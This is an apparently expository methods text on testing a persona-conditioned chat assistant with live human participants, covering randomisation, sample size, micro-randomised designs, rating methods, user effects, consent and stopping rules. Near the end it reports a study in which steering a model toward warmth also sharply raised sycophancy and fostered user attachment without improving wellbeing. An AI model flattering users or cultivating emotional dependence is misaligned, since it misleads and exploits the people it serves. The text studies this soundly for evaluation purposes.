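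One human conversation per scenario is a poor standard for this purpose, because people differ too. When Dou and colleagues had two people work on the same maths problem with the same model, their ratings differed by more than one point out of ten in 56% of cases. The comparison should be between groups of users, with a rough estimate of how much two groups of people would differ.

Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to open-ended social conversation, where many personas are used. A simulator that convincingly plays an airline customer still needs to be checked in other roles, such as a worried tenant.

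The report of a live test should name the simulated user, give its full instructions and stopping rule, and show the result for each version of the user. Suppose the nonchalance instruction raises late replies by 1.3 points with one prompted user, 1.2 with another and 0.5 with a user trained on tenants' chats. The evaluator should report all three figures because the average, 1.0, matches none of them. The evaluator should also read the conversations with the trained user first, since they may contain requests that the other two never made.

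## Live tests with people

When tests with different simulated users give different results for how well a persona lasts, an evaluator needs conversations with people to find out which result is more accurate. The evaluator can also use these conversations to measure how the persona affects users, such as whether a worried tenant feels calmer afterwards or puts off a call they should have made.

### Randomising whole conversations

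The basic design randomly assigns each participant to either the nonchalant assistant or the unconditioned baseline for the whole conversation. Both groups get the same scenarios and instructions. The two versions should run at the same time, because crowd workers differ from day to day. Smith and colleagues found that ratings of single chatbots depended so much on the day that they collected ratings for all four of their models simultaneously.

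If each participant has several conversations, the evaluator must randomise either conversations or people. Someone who talks to the nonchalant assistant on Monday may be calmer, or warier, with the baseline on Tuesday. This carryover may be acceptable in a test of tone with short, unrelated chats. In a test of trust or attachment, each person should stay in one group throughout.

Participants, like the judge, shouldn't know which version they have. Some will guess anyway, so it's worth asking them at the end which one they think they had.

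Some participants will leave early, possibly because of the model. In *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019) found that many people left after expressing negative feelings, and that people tended to leave when the chatbot's replies had little to do with their messages.

Suppose 100 people start talking to the nonchalant assistant, 70 are still there at reply 15, and 63 of them get a nonchalant reply. Adherence is 90% in the conversations that lasted, but only 63% of the people who started got a nonchalant fifteenth reply. If the evaluator drops the 30 who left, the remaining people may no longer be comparable with those in the baseline group, because the baseline may have driven away a different sort of person. The evaluator can pay everyone to complete a fixed number of exchanges, although this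 keeps people talking who would otherwise have given up. Alternatively, the evaluator can let people leave and report early exit as a separate result alongside the 63%.

The evaluator should register the main measure, the analysis and the sample size before collecting any data. Human tests often end with a long questionnaire. If it has eight unrelated measures, each tested at the 5% level, there is a 34% chance of at least one significant difference even if the condition has no effect. For the nonchalant assistant, the main measure could be each conversation's mean nonchalance score, with the mean of the last five replies as a secondary measure.

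The difference between the groups is the effect of being assigned to the nonchalant assistant, not the effect of having a nonchalant conversation. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) illustrates this with a chatbot instructed to be uncivil. A therapist steers it towards civility, while an internet troll insults it and the conversation escalates. Both are in the same group, but they have very different conversations because of who they are.

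The same problem affects comparisons within the nonchalant group. If the people with the most relaxed conversations were also the most satisfied, this may be because easygoing users draw out relaxed replies and are easy to please. Randomisation guards against this problem only in comparisons between the groups as assigned.

### How many conversations

The number of conversations needed in each group is roughly:

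n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the conversation means and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d), z₂ is 0.84.

If the conversation means have a standard deviation of 0.6, detecting a difference of 0.2 points takes n = 2 × 0.36 × 7.85 / 0.04, or about 142 conversations per group and 284 in total. At the $5.33 per conversation that Dou and colleagues paid, that would cost about $1,500. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take four times as many.

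Making conversations longer only slightly reduces the number needed. Suppose that 0.30 of the variance of 0.36 comes from lasting differences between conversations, and the other 0.06 comes from variation between replies (a variance of 1.2 divided by 20 replies). Doubling the length to 40 replies halves only the 0.06, so the evaluator would still need 130 conversations per group.

When each person returns for more conversations, the evaluator can recruit fewer people but needs more conversations in total. If each person has three conversations and their scores have an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1.6, and the evaluator needs 76 people and 228 conversations per group.

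### Switching the condition on and off

Most of the variance in this example comes from lasting differences between conversations. An evaluator can remove these differences by switching the condition on and off at random within each conversation, so that every conversation is its own baseline.

Health researchers call a design like this a micro-randomised trial. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes HeartSteps, a 42-day trial of phone messages that suggested a walk or a short break from sitting. Five times a day, the software sent a suggestion with probability 0.6, and a wristband counted the person's steps over the next 30 minutes. Each person was therefore randomised up to 210 times.

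In a dialogue test, the software would randomly choose between the two kinds of reply before each one, and the judge would score that reply. With the variances above and ten replies of each kind per conversation, the difference between the two mean scores within one conversation has a variance of 1.2/10 + 1.2/10, or 0.24. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would then take about 48 conversations instead of 284, if the condition has the same effect in every conversation.

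However, this design estimates a different effect. The nonchalant replies stay in the history when the condition is off, and the model may copy them. Suppose only the previous reply matters, and the average scores are the same as in the earlier example with plain and nonchalant histories. Without the instruction, the model scores 2.4 after a plain reply and 3.5 after a nonchalant one. With the instruction, it scores 3.8 and 4.1. If the instruction alone determines whether the previous reply was nonchalant, the designs give these results:

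| Design | Condition on | Condition off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversations with or without the condition | 4.10 | 2.40 | 1.70 |
| Condition on for a random half of replies | 3.95 | 2.95 | 1.00 |
| Condition on for a random 90% of replies | 4.07 | 3.39 | 0.68 |

The estimated effect ranges from 0.68 to 1.70, even though the model and the instruction are the same in every row. A micro-randomised trial estimates what Qian and colleagues call a causal excursion effect, the effect of departing once from the current schedule. They warn that this effect depends on the schedule. A message that works well when people get one every other day may do almost nothing when they get four a day and have stopped paying attention.

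The evaluator can estimate part of the carry-over by comparing replies that follow two consecutive "on" choices with replies that follow two consecutive "off" choices. This doesn't work for long sequences, because with a coin flip before each reply, the condition would be on for all 20 replies in only about one conversation in a million.

Carry-over can also reduce the savings in sample size. *Comparison of Aggregated N-of-1 Trials with Parallel and Crossover Randomized Controlled Trials* simulated trials that switch each patient repeatedly between treatments. In four scenarios, these trials needed 30, 30, 30 and 150 patients for 80% power with a small carry-over effect, and 50, 50, 100 and 200 with a large one. Carry-over did not affect trials that kept each patient on one treatment, but repeated switching still gave more power than those trials as long as the carry-over effect was no larger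 than the treatment effect.

Another problem with a dialogue test is that the user notices the switching. An assistant that is nonchalant about the rent, then formal, then nonchalant again may seem unstable, and people won't react to it as they would to one that is consistently nonchalant.

Switching is better suited to brief additions such as reminders. Qian and colleagues recommend randomising once, at the start, to learn which of two fixed strategies works better, and repeatedly to learn when to deliver something. BariFit, their example trial of support after weight-loss surgery, did both. Similarly, an evaluator could assign each conversation to the nonchalant assistant or the baseline, then randomly send or withhold a reminder before each reply in the nonchalant group. This would show whether a reminder helps more at reply 15 than at reply 5, or more after a lapse.

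### When the user picks the next reply

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people prefer an assistant trained against simulated users. It uses the side-by-side design of Smith and colleagues, in which the chat continues from whichever model's reply the user picks.

Suh and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, in conversation with different simulated users. One was a general model prompted to role-play as a person, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages from real users. With the role-playing simulator, the judges' average score for the assistant rose from 68.5 out of 100 before training to 88.5 after.

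The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Participants chose a topic they knew something about and worked on it for at least five turns. Two of the assistants, picked at random, answered them side by side.

| Comparison | Choices won by the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing simulator, against the untrained assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
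| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against the untrained assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against the role-playing one | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

The model gained 20 points with the role-playing simulator, but people showed no detectable preference for it. A developer who tested only with that simulator would have reported a large improvement. This is the clearest evidence so far that simulated results should be checked with people, although it covers only writing tasks and one small model.

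These win rates don't show how either assistant would have managed a whole conversation alone, because they measure preferences between next replies after a shared history that includes turns from both. An assistant that becomes repetitive in its own conversations might seem fine here, since the other assistant's turns would interrupt the repetition.

This problem is serious for a persona. If people choose the nonchalant reply 70% of the time, about 70% of the assistant turns in the baseline's history are nonchalant. The baseline may copy them, which would make the two models look more alike than they are. The mixture depends on the user's taste, so the amount of copying varies from person to person. This method can show which reply people prefer at a given moment, but not whether a persona lasts.

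### Which human ratings detect a difference

Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared ratings of single replies with ratings of live chats, using 12 chatbots. Six were standard designs, and the other six had extra training to keep track of emotion and meaning. In the fixed-context test, annotators chose the better of two replies or declared a tie. Between 27% and 39% of the quality judgments were ties, and annotators agreed very little (the median kappa was 0.18 on one dataset and 0.12 on the other, where 0 means agreement no better than chance).

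In the live test, people chatted with a chatbot for at least three turns and then rated it, which gave 565 ratings. The chatbots with extra training did significantly better overall (p = 0.003). But this result pools all 12 chatbots and five kinds of rating, while the researchers report the static results one pair at a time. In all six pairs, the chatbot with extra training got higher quality ratings in both tests, though the static ratings were noisier.

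The stronger argument for live chats is that they revealed faults no single reply could show. One chatbot apologised after being called weird, which looks sensible as a single reply, but in a live conversation it kept apologising.

The researchers also tried to predict the live ratings automatically, by having each chatbot talk to itself for ten turns. They scored these conversations with a formula that combined measures such as sentiment and similarity of meaning between messages, with weights fitted to the human ratings of the other chatbots. The scores had a correlation above 0.7 with people's ratings, compared with less than 0.5 for earlier automatic measures. But with only 12 chatbots, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.9. Self-play is also unsuitable for testing a persona, because both speakers would have the same one and neither would challenge it.

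Smith and colleagues asked which method of collecting human ratings separates two models best. They compared a version of the chatbot BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters with three alternatives: the same model without a minimum reply length, a much smaller model, and a model of the same size without training on dialogue. They expected the main version to be better each time, so a higher win rate meant a more sensitive method. These are the results when people judged which model they preferred:

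| Method | Against shorter replies | Against the smaller model | Against no dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two replies at each turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Compare two finished chats with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Compare two finished chats of a model with itself | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Rate each reply from one model | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Rate one model at the end of the chat | 58% | 60% | 71% |

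No method was best for every comparison. Comparing whole chats worked well for differences in length, which are obvious side by side. Choosing between replies worked best for comparisons with the model that had no dialogue training, probably because a nonsensical reply is easy to notice during a conversation. Rating the chat at the end worked slightly better than the other methods for comparisons with the smaller model, where the differences were subtle.

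The researchers also chose the scoring rules that separated the models most. To score the choices between replies, they left out the first turn and counted which model won more turns in each conversation. Counting every choice separately gives 63%, 48% and 80% instead. Because the table covers only three pairs of models, it is more useful as a warning against relying on one method than as a guide to which method to choose.

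Ratings of later replies predicted a chat's final rating more strongly than ratings of earlier ones, which suggests that people remember the end best. A persona that fades late in the conversation could therefore lower the final rating more than one that starts badly and recovers.

*What makes a good conversation?* (Abigail See and colleagues, 2019) reports one of the first large live tests of conditioned models. The study controlled how often a chatbot repeated itself, used rare words and asked questions, and how closely it stayed to the user's last message. Each setting was fixed for the whole conversation. More than 100 crowd workers chatted with each of 28 versions for six turns and then answered eight questions about it.

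The rating method also affected their results. Chatbots that used rarer words didn't get clearly higher ratings for interestingness after the live chats. But when other workers compared finished chats side by side, they found three of these chatbots more interesting than the comparison model 84%, 76% and 56% of the time. An evaluator can combine the two methods by randomly assigning whole conversations to models and having outside raters compare pairs of transcripts. This makes differences easier to see, and each model still works from its own conversation history.

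The best setting also depended on which quality people were rating. They found the chatbot most engaging when 65.7% of its replies contained a question, but rated it the best listener at 48.9%. Before the live test, the researchers read 100 examples and picked a setting that seemed to make the chatbot less likely to ignore the user. The people who talked to it rated it a slightly worse listener than the version without that control.

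Controls can also interfere with each other over several turns. When the researchers added a penalty for repeated word pairs, a setting meant to put a question in every reply did so only 79.7% of the time. The chatbot had already used phrases such as "do you" and "what is", so the penalty made it less likely to ask another question.

### Effects on the user

A model can express a condition perfectly and still be bad for the person talking to it. A fixed-context test can count warm or dismissive phrases, but it can't show whether a user grows attached to the model or ignores a real problem, because it has no user. The user and the model can also influence each other. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) tracked the positions of both the person and the model at every turn of debates on 50 controversial topics. An evaluator could similarly score both speakers at every turn to see whether users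 become more nonchalant or the assistant becomes more worried.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues followed users for a month. They steered Llama 3.1 70B towards or away from "relationship-seeking", which includes simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. They used five steering strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm), with the unsteered model at 0.

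The researchers first checked that the condition worked. In a study with 297 people, the model seemed more relationship-seeking as the steering strength increased, with little loss of coherence. They also simulated users who asked the model partway through to change its style, for example by acting more like a tool. At strengths of ±1.5, the steered model's score moved by less than 0.25 on a 10-point scale, while models with a prompted persona moved by 3.9 to 4.5 points. This stability is useful in a live test, where participants' requests might otherwise override the condition, although the main trials used weaker steering.

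In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment determined how strongly the model was steered for each person, whether they discussed emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the model could use summaries of their earlier chats. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again a month later.

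| Outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Relationship-seeking models minus relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the model as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |

Testing only a single chat would have been misleading. People found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of the week increased over the month, and did so faster with the relationship-seeking models. Emotional health was no better with these models than with the cold ones (difference of 0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.05). In the single-session trial, steering had no significant effect on people's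 interest in AI companionship a month later.

The model's appeal probably faded because the users changed rather than because the model drifted. Half of the participants got a model with no memory of earlier sessions, so it started afresh each day, and they found it as engaging as the other half found the model with memory.

These differences are between warm and cold models, so they don't measure the effect of adding warmth to an ordinary assistant. Attachment and interest in future companionship peaked at a condition strength of 0.5 and were lower at 1, so a trial that compared only the unsteered model with the strongest version would have missed the peak.

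Besides warmth, steering also changed the model's sycophancy, its tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The average sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at a steering strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. The trial shows that these changes together increased attachment, but it can't separate the effect of friendliness from that of flattery. Fresh and Shin describe this as a general problem with text, because changing one feature of a message usually changes others.

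Trials like this are expensive. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour and collected ratings of 37,556 conversations, so wages for the conversations would have been about £38,000 to £75,000, not counting surveys and bonuses. That expense is hard to justify for every new persona, but reasonable for one that a company plans to offer to millions of people as a daily companion.

### Consent and stopping rules

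Participants need to know about the risks even if they don't know which version they have. For the nonchalant assistant, the consent form could explain that some versions may play down problems and that no version is a source of legal or medical advice. It should also state that people can leave at any time and still be paid for the time they spent.

Choosing participants involves a trade-off between realism and safety. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 451 people played airline and retail customers, so none of their own money was at stake. But someone pretending to be late with the rent isn't really worried and may find a breezy answer funny. People who are actually behind on rent would react more realistically, but they could be harmed. It is sensible to begin with small problems that participants really have, such as a burnt dinner, and move to more serious ones only if the early conversations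 cause no trouble.

Kirk and colleagues had approval from two ethics bodies. Every conversation included a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers, but participants used it only for technical problems. Participants also received educational resources every week and a full explanation at the end. Endings also need some care, since 15.8% of people who chose to say goodbye to the coldest model felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other strengths.

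Some situations should override the condition. HeartSteps never sent a walking suggestion when the phone's sensors indicated that the person might be driving. Similarly, the software should drop the nonchalant persona and show sources of help if a participant mentions chest pains or self-harm. The evaluator should register this rule in advance, apply it in both groups and keep participants who trigger it in the analysis. The test then doesn't measure how the persona would have behaved in these emergencies.

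The whole trial also needs a stopping rule. Someone outside the research team who can see which group each participant is in should review reported harms on a fixed schedule and stop the trial if the harms pass a limit set beforehand. If the trial may also stop early because the persona appears to work, the analysis should allow for repeated checks of the main measure, since they otherwise make a false positive more likely.

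A trial can report no harm even when the risk is substantial. If none of the 142 people in the nonchalant group comes to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 2%. A sample large enough to detect a 0.2-point change in tone is much too small to rule out rare harms.
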